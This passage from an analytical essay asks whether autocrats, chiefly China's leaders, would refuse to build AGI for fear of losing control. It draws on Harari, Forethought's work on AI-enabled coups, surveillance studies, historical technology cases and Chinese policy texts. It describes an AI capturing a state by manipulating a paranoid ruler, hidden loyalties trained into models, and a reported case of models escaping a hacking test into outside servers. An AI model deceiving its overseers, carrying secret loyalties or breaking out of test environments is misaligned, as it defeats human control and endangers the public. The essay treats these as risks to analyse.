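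Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, rejected Tegmark's prediction in the article that Newsio reprints. She said people had wrongly predicted that China would limit the internet's capabilities for fear of its effect on Party rule. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it may do at home. Such restrictions would deal with an AGI that embarrasses the Party or helps its opponents, but not with one that its developers cannot control, because that system would be dangerous even inside the laboratory.

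### Capturing a state through its leader

Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, thinks an AI could take over an autocracy without defeating its army. In a highly centralised state, it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. Harari makes this argument in his book *Nexus* and repeats it in a SpotMedia interview, *AI is not all good news for dictators*.

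Harari reasons from how rulers have usually lost power. He says no Roman emperor or Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution, but their own subordinates could always overthrow them or turn them into puppets. SuperSummary's guide to his book *Nexus* notes that he uses examples of subordinates who isolated a ruler and controlled what he knew. One is the emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and relied on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for news from Rome. An AI that filtered a leader's intelligence reports would be in a similar position, and the leader could not frighten or punish it as he could a human subordinate.

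Suspicion of his colleagues would make a ruler easier to manipulate. In *Nexus*, Harari imagines an algorithm that warns a leader that his defence minister is about to have him killed. If the leader believes every such warning, the algorithm controls who serves in his government, but if he ignores a true one, he may die. He could ask other colleagues to check the warning if he trusted them, but a paranoid leader got the algorithm because he doesn't.

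Harari's remarks support both sides of the dispute about restraint. He told his interviewer that dictators would hate to build anything stronger than themselves without knowing how to control it. But he has also described dictators as probably "the weakest spot in humanity’s anti-AI shield" (quoted in SuperSummary), and warned that a paranoid dictator might hand unlimited power to a fallible AI, even the power to launch nuclear strikes (reported in CleanTechnica, 2024). In his view, powerful AI endangers autocrats and so gives them a strong reason to be careful, but they may well fail to notice the danger or act on it.

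Harari also explains why a ruler might be tempted to rely on AI. In the twentieth century, the Soviet Union concentrated information at the centre, where human officials could not analyse it all efficiently, and the more decentralised United States worked better. Harari thinks that replacing those officials with AI might make centralised systems superior. But any such gain would come from the same arrangement that would let an AI capture the state, in which all information reaches one adviser at the top.

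The danger Harari describes doesn't require AGI. He differs from Tegmark in considering it extremely unlikely that a single computer will decide to kill everyone and take over the world. A system that is good only at sorting intelligence and writing persuasive reports might be able to mislead a leader. If so, a ruler who refused AGI would still be exposed, and keeping several human sources of advice would protect him whether or not he built it. Harari's comparison of political systems is also limited because it relies on how the institutions look on paper. An American president can order a nuclear launch on his own authority, and some autocrats have to persuade a committee.

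### The people who command it

A ruler who trusts an AGI might still fear the people who control it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person or a very small group might use advanced AI to seize a state. Its argument starts from the number of people a coup requires today. If a plot needs 50 officers and each has a 5 per cent chance of betraying it, it stays secret only about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If AI systems do the work and the plot needs only three people, it stays secret about 86 per cent of the time. This calculation is rough, but it shows how removing people from the chain of command could make a coup much easier to keep secret.

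One way a coup could begin is within the official hierarchy, when a head of state, a general or a security chief replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only him. He may do this openly and for ordinary reasons, such as cost or speed, and nobody needs to have planned a coup yet. But it removes soldiers and civil servants who might have refused an illegal order. In an autocracy, a security ministry that automated before the army did could become much stronger than you would expect from its budget.

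Another threat to a ruler could come from the developers. Someone with enough authority over an AI project could train a hidden loyalty to himself into its systems. If the government's tests missed it and the army adopted the systems, they could later act for him instead of the ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are especially concerned about projects in which AI systems do most of the research, because a hidden loyalty could then pass to later models with few humans in a position to notice. A ruler would find this harder to prevent than an ordinary conspiracy, because his secret police know how to follow army officers but may have nobody able to inspect a model.

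A faction might also keep the best systems to itself. Senior people in a company or a government programme could use exclusive access to capabilities in strategy, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons design to increase their power gradually, and attempt a coup only when they are confident of winning. Nobody outside the group would have comparable systems to detect or resist it. The danger to a ruler is greatest when the project is very secret, but he would normally demand that it be kept secret from foreigners.

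The ruler himself could use the same routes to stop depending on people who can disobey him. Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist dictator, had one of the most extensive secret police forces in Europe, but he fell in December 1989 after the army stopped defending him. A ruler with an obedient automated army would not have to worry about that. So an autocrat who has studied how other autocrats fell may decide that AGI removes the danger he fears most.

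However, he would be exchanging one risk for another. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's report argued that anyone who seizes power through AI has to trust it while doing so and cannot easily use humans to keep it in check, which makes it easier for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The same applies to a sitting ruler who replaces his guards with AI. If he thinks his human soldiers have a 10 per cent chance of betraying him and an automated force has a 4 per cent chance, he will probably automate. That may be a serious mistake if nobody can measure the second risk and the 4 per cent estimate comes from the engineers who supply the force.

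Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, access to the most advanced systems for several independent parties, and purchases from more than one supplier. An autocrat would want audits, which protect him from his engineers, and several suppliers, which make him less dependent on one company head. But he would not want to share access, because that would give other powerful people the means to resist or replace him. The measures that best protect a country from a coup would also prevent its ruler from using AGI to escape all restraint.

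Nobody is known to have carried out a coup with advanced AI, so the evidence is indirect. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a "Crackdown Era" from 2020 to late 2022, in which the Party reasserted control over technology companies, though it later loosened restrictions for the sake of growth. The crackdown was not about AGI, but it shows how this leadership treated people whose companies had become powerful, which was to discipline the companies and keep the technology. A leadership that came to fear the head of an AI company would probably do the same, by putting officials inside the company or bringing its work under the state.

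A ruler who fears the people in command could therefore start a state-led AGI project where none had existed. The danger would remain, because the ruler would then have to fear the official who runs the state's project, and would face the guardianship dilemma again.

### Censors and cameras

AGI would also change the society a ruler governs. A language model composes new text for each user, so censors cannot read everything in advance. A model that was capable enough could help a protest organiser as readily as it could help a police officer. AGI might also put large numbers of people out of work. Rulers have strong reasons to fear crowds of unemployed people, though automation would also make the state less dependent on those people's labour and taxes.

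China's censors have already faced a mild form of this problem. Because chatbots might say the wrong thing, the government requires public ones and their underlying models to pass a review before release. *Artificial Intelligence*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, calls this a de facto licensing regime. In August 2023 the regulator approved Baidu's ERNIE Bot and ten other models, which MERICS takes as a sign that censorship is not an insurmountable obstacle. An AGI kept inside a state laboratory would not need this review, because the public would never use it.

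AGI appeals to rulers as a tool for surveillance. Harari told SpotMedia that Romania's secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers but still couldn't follow everyone all the time. He said that in Iran today, cameras recognise women who drive without a headscarf, even in their own cars, and the authorities punish them, for instance by confiscating the car.

The best evidence that such systems work comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial recognition helps local governments suppress unrest, and whether those governments' purchases then help the companies that make it. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and matched them with data on 2,997,105 government procurement contracts and 7,837 companies that produce facial-recognition AI. Public security agencies awarded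 28,023 of the contracts with these companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

After unrest in a prefecture, its public security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the following quarter. This alone does not show that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked only at the variation in unrest that came from weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious direct effect on what police departments buy. They found similar results. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Those that had bought more AI later hired fewer police, and more of the people they did hire worked in skilled desk jobs.

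Showing that the technology reduced unrest was harder, because the places that buy the most of it are also the places where people protest most. The researchers therefore looked at weather that usually brings protests, and found that it produced less unrest in prefectures that already had more public security AI. AI bought by other government bodies made no such difference, which suggests that the policing systems were responsible rather than some general feature of technologically advanced cities.

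The companies benefited as well. Beraja and colleagues treated a public security contract as politically motivated if the prefecture had seen above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and some of these were for commercial customers. The company was also three times as likely to begin exporting. The researchers found no sign that companies without contracts suffered, so the gains probably did not come at their expense.

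This directly challenges the idea that autocrats have to choose between innovation and power. Unlike the innovations behind the political replacement effect, facial recognition made local governments more secure, and their purchases led to more of it. The researchers do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, and they describe the new products as mostly small inventions. They also cannot observe the political motive, so they infer it from the timing of contracts. More importantly for AGI, a facial-recognition system has no plans and cannot refuse an order. The study therefore shows what a ruler can gain from an AI that stays a tool, but not what he would do about one that might not remain one.

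Surveillance also has a drawback that its buyers may not expect. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the Journal of Democracy, points out that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. A low one leads police to punish many harmless people, which creates resentment, while a high one misses genuine opponents. If 3,000 of the 30 million people in the Heilongjiang contract were potential organisers of unrest, a system that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everybody else would produce about 303,000 names, only one in a hundred of them correct. A higher threshold might flag just 3,000 innocent people but miss half the organisers. According to the article, this trade-off has led China to alternate between tightening and abrupt loosening.

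A more intelligent system would make fewer mistakes at any given threshold, so this problem gives a ruler a reason to want better AI.

### False confidence

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, doubt that autocrats can use AI to avoid the political risks of elections and open debate and still learn reliably whether their subjects like what they are doing. The AI system may have biases, and an autocracy has few ways of discovering them. If a hiring algorithm in a democracy discriminates against a racial group, members of that group can protest and have some chance of redress. In an autocracy the bias is more likely to go unnoticed, especially by the people at the top.

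Mistakes of this kind can compound. Suppose a system wrongly reports that a province is content. The government closes the offices that collected complaints there, so fewer complaints enter the data and the next report shows the province as even more content. The ruler becomes more confident while knowing less. People who fear punishment also hide their opinions, so the data may have been wrong from the start.

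*Spirals of Delusion* and *AI-tocracy* mostly concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they appear to. Police can check whether a camera has identified the right man, but no one in an autocracy can easily check an estimate of public loyalty, because the government forbids the methods that would test it. AI might therefore be very good at helping a ruler find his opponents but very bad at helping him understand why he has so many. Farrell, Newman and Wallace wrote *Spirals of Delusion* before ChatGPT appeared, and they argue from how institutions work, without measurements like those in *AI-tocracy*.

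Later research on language models offers them some support. An article from the United Nations University describes a Stanford study in which people talked to AI models, some of which flattered them. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said the flattery made users more self-centred and more morally dogmatic. Participants rated the flattering and non-flattering models equally objective, so they could not tell which kind they had used. These were ordinary people, whereas heads of government have advisers to correct them, though those advisers may not help. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents a model in which repression raises the stakes of losing office, so the dictator values loyalty over competence and ends up in an informational bubble. Ministers who flatter such a dictator would reinforce what a flattering AI told him instead of correcting it.

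This weakens the argument for restraint. A ruler cut off from accurate information is in more danger from AGI than he realises, because he overestimates both his own support and his engineers' control over the system. In the table above, these errors move him from the rows where he refuses to build AGI towards those where he builds it at the first sign of a rival.

### Which fears lead to refusal

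Only the fear that nobody can control AGI gives a ruler a reason to refuse it whatever his rivals do. Other dangers depend on who has access to the system, which he can try to change by moving it to a different ministry, arresting someone or disconnecting it from the public internet. These measures don't help if the system itself is the danger. But he will refuse to build AGI only if he is very confident that it can't be controlled. On the illustrative numbers, even 50 per cent confidence that it can be controlled is enough for him to build it when he thinks a rival probably will. The Musk anecdote is the only direct evidence above that Chinese officials have had this fear.

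A cautious leader who fears being manipulated by AI might keep it out of his private office and away from nuclear weapons, and insist on human advisers who can contradict it. He could still build AGI for research or war. He might refuse to build it if he concluded that a superintelligence could manipulate anyone who communicated with it, but by then he would have accepted most of Tegmark's argument.

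A leader who fears the people in command of an AGI project is more likely to take it over than to end it. The exception is a collective leadership in which each member expects someone else to gain control of the system. Its members might agree to have no AGI, much as they might agree to have no supreme commander, but they would need a way to check that none of them was secretly building one. A single dominant leader has no such reason to abstain, and he has a strong reason to proceed because AGI might let him do without disloyal soldiers and officials.

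Of a ruler's fears about AI, fear of its effects on society is the least likely to stop a project. This fear concerns what the public can use, so a ruler can respond with licensing, censorship and limits on automation while the research continues in secret. If the research also yields better surveillance, the ruler has a reason to speed it up. A foreign rival would therefore learn much more from seeing a government limit the capabilities of systems built in its own military laboratories than from seeing it ban a disobedient chatbot.

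## How earlier rulers treated technologies that threatened their power

Past cases can help show whether frightened rulers refuse a technology or merely control it. Earlier rulers faced this choice over railways, computer networks, nuclear weapons, the internet and online finance. The useful facts in each case are whether the leaders saw a threat to their rule, how strong foreign competition was, whether they refused, capped or tamed the technology, and what followed. Capping a technology means permitting less of it than the country could have, and taming it means permitting it on terms that keep it under the ruler's control. The models above suggest that rulers refuse a technology when foreign pressure is weak and tame it when that pressure is strong.

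### Railways in Austria and Russia

The usual example of a ruler who refused a technology is Francis I of Austria. In 1829 Franz Xaver Riepl, a professor in Vienna, proposed a steam railway from Galicia, in the north-east of the empire, through Vienna to the port of Trieste. The Rothschild bank applied in 1830 to build the northern part, and Francis refused. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* quotes him as fearing that a railway might bring revolution into the country, and notes that he had banned new factories in Vienna in 1802. He lost little by waiting, since Austria was at peace and no neighbour yet had a steam railway.

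His refusal lasted about five years. Francis died in 1835, the bank applied again, and his successor Ferdinand approved the line in March 1836. Private investors paid for it, but the state reserved the right to authorise the building and running of railways, according to the company history *Österreichische Bundesbahnen GmbH*. Austria had suffered no military shock in the meantime, so the change of emperor most likely explains the approval.

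Nicholas I of Russia has a similar reputation. Shchukin (2026), in *The Political Economy of Industrialization*, repeats the common view that he held railways back in the interests of landowners. But Levin (2021), in *The First Main Line in Russia*, says Nicholas wanted railways more than his ministers did. When the Austrian engineer Franz Anton Gerstner proposed a line from St Petersburg to Moscow, Nicholas wrote in 1835 that he was convinced of the idea, "as before", and doubted only that Gerstner could raise the money. He allowed a short trial line, which opened in 1837. In January 1842, he ordered the line to Moscow, although all his ministers opposed it. Levin wrote for that line's 170th anniversary and is generous to the tsar, but Nicholas's handwritten note from 1835 is better evidence of his views than his later reputation.

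The ministers' stated objections were mostly practical. Egor Kankrin, the finance minister, argued that Russia lacked coal, so locomotives would burn its forests, and that a railway to Kazan was several centuries premature. A reviewer of Richard Haywood's book *Beginnings of Railway Development in Russia in the Reign of Nicholas I* (1969) thought many such arguments had merit, and compared the railway decision to a modern country's decision to enter the atomic age. Officials may have hidden political fears behind their practical objections. The evidence that they feared factories is stronger, since Acemoglu and Robinson report that an 1849 law restricted new ones in Moscow.

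Nicholas insisted on state control of the Moscow line. German bankers offered to build it through a company run largely by foreign investors, if the government guaranteed a 4 per cent return, but he had the treasury pay instead. He approved another railway, from Warsaw to the Austrian frontier, for military reasons. Francis had associated railways with revolution, but RailStaff, a trade magazine, reports that this one was first used to carry troops to crush an uprising in Hungary. Nicholas also moved slowly, and Russia had only about 920 km of track when he died in 1855.

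Russia changed course after losing the Crimean War of 1853–56, in which it had no railway to carry troops and supplies to the front. Alexander II let private and foreign companies build railways, and by 1880 the network exceeded 20,000 km. The defeat probably mattered a great deal, but Alexander came to the throne during the war, so it is hard to separate the effect of the defeat from that of the new tsar. Russia still lagged behind its rivals in 1914, when it needed a month or more to mobilise and concentrate its troops, at least twice as long as the Central Powers, according to 1914-1918-online's *Railways (Russian Empire)*. Nicholas I had died almost sixty years earlier, so his caution can explain only a little of the delay.

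Defeat does not always persuade a government to modernise. Napoleon beat both Prussia and Austria, but Prussia then abolished serfdom and internal trade barriers, while Austria changed much less. In *Defensive Modernization*, Wegner (2014) stresses that the two countries had similar political orders in the first half of the nineteenth century, and rejects Acemoglu and Robinson's view that political institutions determine economic ones. Industrial output later grew much faster in Germany than in Austria-Hungary. On an index of output per person that Shchukin reproduces (Britain in 1900 = 100), Germany rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913, Austria-Hungary from 11 to 32, and Russia from 8 to 20.

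Shchukin also offers a reason for rulers to industrialise when they face no foreign threat. In his model, a landowner rules and a capitalist decides whether to try to overthrow him. A successful revolt might put either the capitalist or the workers in power, and the workers would take his capital. Suppose that holding office is worth 10 to the capitalist, his capital earns him 6, and the two outcomes are equally likely. He revolts, because he could gain 10 and lose only 6. If the state builds railways that raise his income to 12, he has more to lose than to gain, and he stays loyal. A government could use AI contracts to win over the heads of AI companies in the same way, but it could not win over an AI system that had nothing to lose.

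### A Soviet network that nobody forbade

In the 1960s the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed linking computers across the country so that planners in Moscow could manage the whole economy. The network, known as OGAS, would have had one centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local ones. The leadership had little to fear from it, since a network that reported on every factory should have made central control easier. They also faced competition from the United States, which was building ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. According to The History of Computing (2020), a podcast, Soviet officials tried to respond to ARPANET but could not get past their own infighting. The finance minister opposed OGAS, officials argued over which ministry would control it, and the full proposal failed in 1970.

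Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) is a history of the Soviet attempt to build a national computer network. A review in Technology and Society quotes his diagnosis of "entrenched bureaucratic corruption and conflicts of interest". According to a review on Danny Reviews, Peters also thinks the Soviet administration was too flexible rather than too rigid, with managers pursuing conflicting aims. One institute gave up on networks and turned to less controversial work, such as modelling single enterprises. By 1989 the project had faded away. Peters does not regard the failure as inevitable, so a more determined leadership might have succeeded.

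The Soviet Union had no national network in 1975 because officials stood in the way, not because the Politburo was afraid of one. A foreign analyst could easily have assumed that the Politburo was afraid, and relying on that assumption would have been dangerous, because a leadership that wants a technology can remove the officials who are blocking it. Ministries that expect AGI to expose them or replace their staff might obstruct it for years, but only for as long as their leaders allow it.

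### Stalin, Beria and the physicists

Stalin did overcome such obstacles to get an atomic bomb, though not at first. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London obtained a British report that concluded a bomb was feasible within a few years. Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was approaching, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives this account in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. He, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, learned a good deal about the American programme but felt no urgency, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). In May 1945 the project's leaders asked for only 400 more people for its main laboratory.

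Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin made building an atomic bomb the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to spare no expense, although the war had killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet people and devastated the country. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The first test came in August 1949, two years later than Kurchatov had promised.

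Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima is better evidence for the effect of foreign pressure than the railways are, because the ruler stayed the same and only his circumstances changed. However, Hiroshima also proved that the weapon worked, so Stalin was reacting to better evidence that the project would succeed as well as to a greater threat. A rival's success with AGI would probably affect other governments in both ways too.

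Stalin had no reason to think the bomb would threaten his rule, but he and Beria distrusted the people who could build it. Beria placed a secret policeman in every nuclear plant as a kind of deputy director. One of them told Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, that he received many letters denouncing Khariton and believed none of them. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa lost his institute in August 1946 and was put under house arrest. Nuremberg Media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021) attributes the mild terms of his arrest to Stalin's intervention. PBS repeats a story that Beria gave the highest honours to the scientists he would have shot if the test had failed. Holloway doubts that Beria ever drew up a list of punishments, but thinks the story reflects how the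 scientists saw their position.

Soviet leaders relaxed their control where it might have delayed the bomb. Stalin had just ruined Soviet biology by making Trofim Lysenko's false theories official doctrine, and officials were preparing a conference for March 1949 that would have done similar damage to physics. But physicists, unlike biologists, were producing a weapon he urgently wanted, so he cancelled the conference and told Beria to "leave them in peace", as The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995) recounts.

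Beria could not judge the scientists' work himself. When one of them showed him some plutonium, he asked how he could know what it was. The scientist told him to feel that it was warm, and Beria replied that somebody could have heated it. The scientist invited him to stay all night and see whether it cooled, but Beria walked off. At the 1949 test, he asked a physicist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 whether this one looked the same. This check was crude but good, because the explosion showed that the bomb worked, whereas a ruler has no comparable test for an AGI's loyalty.

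After Stalin died in March 1953, other Soviet leaders feared Beria's ambitions. They arrested him that June and had him shot in December. They were probably more worried about his control of the police than his role in the bomb project, which continued without him.

### The internet and the platform companies in China

China connected to the global internet in 1994, five years after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. Its leaders knew that the network could help their opponents, but they also wanted the growth it would bring. From 1996 the government required international traffic to pass through gateways that the state controlled, where it later installed filters. It also held websites responsible for what their users posted. In 2009, after riots in Xinjiang, it blocked Facebook and Twitter and cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months. The Communist Party still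 rules China, which now has more than a billion internet users and several of the world's largest internet companies.

This is the strong precedent behind Kendra Schaefer's objection to Tegmark. China's leaders saw the internet as a threat to their rule, but they adopted it anyway and brought it under control. They did so under little foreign military pressure, since no rival was threatening to use the internet to overpower China. But they had an advantage they might not have with AGI. Foreign websites reached Chinese users through a few connections that the state could monitor, and Chinese companies could replace the services it blocked.

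In 2020 the government began to act against some of those companies. Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba that runs the payment app Alipay, was about to raise around $34 billion in what would have been the largest share offering in history. In late October its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in the speech mentioned earlier, and the authorities halted the offering two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position, and ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

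The leadership may not have seen Ant as a threat to its rule. By mid-2020 Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans and kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, which would have worried regulators in any country. Ma's fame and public defiance suggest a political motive as well. Alipay kept operating throughout the crackdown. Alibaba lost more than two-thirds of its market value by late 2022, and both the crackdown and the slowing economy contributed to the loss. In February 2025, with growth still weak and American pressure increasing, Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

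### Does the pattern hold?

The table treats Russian railways before and after the Crimean War as separate decisions, which makes seven in all.

| Decision | Did leaders see a threat to their rule? | Foreign competition | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian railways, Francis I | Yes, by most accounts | Weak | Refused | His successor approved a line in 1836 |
| Russian railways, Nicholas I | Possibly from factories, less clearly from railways | Weak until 1853 | Built slowly under state control | Defeat in Crimea, with 920 km of track in 1855 |
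| Russian railways, Alexander II | Less than in falling behind | Strong | Expanded with private and foreign money | Over 20,000 km by 1880, but slow mobilisation in 1914 |
| OGAS | No sign of it, though ministries felt threatened | Strong | Let rival ministries block it | Faded away by 1989 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | From the people involved, not the weapon | Very strong after Hiroshima | Built it under police supervision | Successful test in 1949 |
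| Chinese internet | Yes | Moderate and mostly commercial | Tamed it | Over a billion users, and the Party still rules |
| Ant and other platforms | Disputed | Strong in chips, weak in payments | Capped and tamed the companies | Lost value, then a partial reconciliation |

Three of the seven decisions fit the expected pattern. Francis refused railways when foreign pressure was weak, and Alexander II and Stalin went ahead when it was strong, although Alexander relied less on state control than expected. Two decisions do not fit the pattern. Nicholas built a railway when no foreign power was forcing him to, and the Soviet Union failed to build OGAS despite American competition.

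The Chinese cases could count either way. The internet fits if commercial competition counts as strong pressure. The action against Ant fits if the overall rivalry between China and the United States matters, but not if the test is whether foreigners threatened China in online payments. The narrower test, about online payments, seems more sensible to me, but the choice is open. The score therefore ranges from three to five out of seven, compared with an average of three or four from tossing a coin.

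Narrowing the test to the technology in question does explain why Beijing could subsidise chip makers while it was punishing payment and shopping companies.

Of the seven rulers, only Francis refused outright, and his refusal lasted no longer than his reign. Most of the others tried to own or supervise the technology, which suggests that a government afraid of AGI is more likely to delay it or try to build an obedient version than to renounce it. The railway cases suggest that a new ruler can reverse a policy as quickly as a war can, so a foreign government that relies on one leader's caution should consider who might replace him.

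Seven decisions from three countries are too few to support a general rule, and these were chosen because they are well known. Four come from Russia or the Soviet Union, and none comes from a democracy. A different selection might include more refusals, such as cases where a ruler suppressed a technology so early that historians rarely discuss it. The reasoning may also be circular, because historians often infer a ruler's fear from his refusal, as the conflicting accounts of Nicholas illustrate.

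None of these technologies could pursue aims of its own, so rulers could control them by controlling people. Beria's agents watched physicists, China's filters blocked what people wrote and read, and its regulators punished company owners such as Ma, who lost control of Alipay. The cases therefore give good reason to expect rulers to try to control AGI, but hardly any reason to expect them to succeed.

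## Reading what China's leaders say about AI and control

Since 2024, Chinese officials have increasingly written and spoken about AI that escapes human control. Their statements are the most direct evidence outsiders have on whether the leadership sees a danger in AGI, but they are hard to interpret. Victor (2024), in *China's Thickening Information Fog*, notes that China has been a "hard target" for American intelligence agencies since 1949, and analysts without secret sources have little to go on except what the Party chooses to publish.

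### How to weigh a Party text

The author's rank usually matters most. A speech by Xi Jinping commits the Party in a way that a minister's article does not, and a minister's article counts for more than a professor's. But ideas also travel upwards. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi, and is also shaped by what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls a "world of ideas". A professor's warning is weak evidence of current policy, but it may be an early sign of what officials will write later.

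An article's weight also depends on its outlet. An article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, carries more weight than a commentary on the journal's website. But even a top outlet may print someone's personal opinion. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, ran *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation in which the AI researcher Zeng Yi told one of the paper's commentators that safety should come first. When China Daily published excerpts in English, its editors added that the views were not necessarily the paper's. Zeng also contrasted superintelligence with AGI, which he described as an information-processing tool with broad prospects, so an official who agreed with him could fear superintelligence and still want AGI.

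An outlet may also relay a warning without endorsing it. In *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, Cowhig (2026) translates a report from the nationalist tabloid Global Times about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The censors let Chinese readers see this, which suggests that the subject is not taboo. But the warning came from Americans and concerned an American company, so printing it carried no political risk for the Party.

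What someone can gain from a statement depends on its intended audience. When Xi visits the White House, he is speaking to foreign governments and may hope to win something from them. A minister who writes in an official magazine is mostly telling other officials what to think and do. The distinction isn't sharp, because foreign analysts read the domestic journals and Party writers know they do.

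Analysts also look for repeated phrases, and it matters who used them first. Officials routinely copy phrases from Xi's latest speech, which shows obedience but reveals little about their own views. If Xi takes up a phrase that specialists used a year earlier, the leadership has probably adopted their idea. Finally, a warning is much better evidence of restraint if it includes instructions for officials to stop something, or to get permission before starting it, than if it is only a general call to be careful.

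All of this helps only if the reader knows which danger an author has in mind. Chinese texts on AI mix at least three fears: that enemies will use AI against the Party, that AI will disturb society, and that AI itself will escape control. These fears lead a government to different policies. In the earlier worked example, a ruler built sooner when he had more fear of a rival's AGI and waited when he had more fear of his own AGI. Fear of social disorder mostly leads to limits on what the public can use.

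### The regulator's frameworks

In August 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) found that AI safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. An AI safety framework followed in September, prepared under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, it was the first such Chinese document to explicitly describe a future loss of control. Its drafters wrote that they could not rule out an AI that would obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

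This is clearly a fear of AI itself, and it is close to what Max Tegmark thinks Beijing should fear. But the drafters were specialists listing possible risks, and they could write "cannot be ruled out" without thinking the risk was large.

The regulator published an expanded version in September 2025, which says AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. This change matters because the restraint argument requires leaders to see the danger while they can still act. A government that expects a leap can't wait and decide later, because it may get no warning. The new version also added the governance principle "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which made it an official aim to prevent the danger the earlier version had described. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained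 that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

A ministry could follow this principle by refusing to train a dangerous system or by training it and adding monitors and an off switch, and the wording does not favour refusal. The principle had some influence on later rules, since May 2026 guidelines for AI agents list "operational loss of control" among the risks that developers must manage.

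### Xi in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first in-person appearance there since the event began in 2018. According to the official summary in Beijing Review's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), he asked how humans can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. NDTV reports that he also called for AI to "always remain under human control".

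Xi's concern echoes what the regulator's specialists had written in the two previous years, so the idea appears to have moved up to China's top leader, but it became vaguer. The specialists described machines that copy themselves and seek power, whereas "human control" could mean that engineers can correct a system, that an official must approve its decisions, or that the right humans are in charge of it. An AGI that did whatever the Party wanted would be under human control in all three senses. The phrase therefore fits a government that hopes to build an obedient AGI at least as well as one that intends to build none.

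Much of the speech concerned other matters. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) reports that Xi asked for more help for poorer countries and urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was objecting to measures such as American export controls on chips. Removing those controls would help China build stronger AI.

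A week later, the *Qiushi* website published a commentary on how officials and readers should think about the danger and the ambition together. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (2026) discusses OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a hacking test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Zhong compares the models to exam candidates who climb out of the room and search the teacher's office for the answers. The commentary takes the problem seriously, warning that a system can reach a harmful result through hundreds of small steps that nobody planned, even if everything it writes is safe. It also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely.

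Zhong then repeats the four main points of Xi's speech and concludes that governments should develop AI and speed up its governance at the same time, and certainly should not refuse to develop or use it. Zhong thinks Europe regulates too strictly, and blames the escape on an American approach that leaves too much to the market. If careless American companies are the cause, China can avoid the danger by supervising its own companies better, without holding them back.

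Party publications disagree on whether AI could have aims of its own. Yang Jianlei (2026) insists that AI is a tool without consciousness or independent judgement, and describes panic about machines replacing humans as a kind of fog that could lead to strategic mistakes. The article, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), appeared the previous month in another Party theory journal. If the leadership had settled on fear of an uncontrollable AGI, it would probably have blocked the article or at least asked for different wording.

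### The spy chief's article

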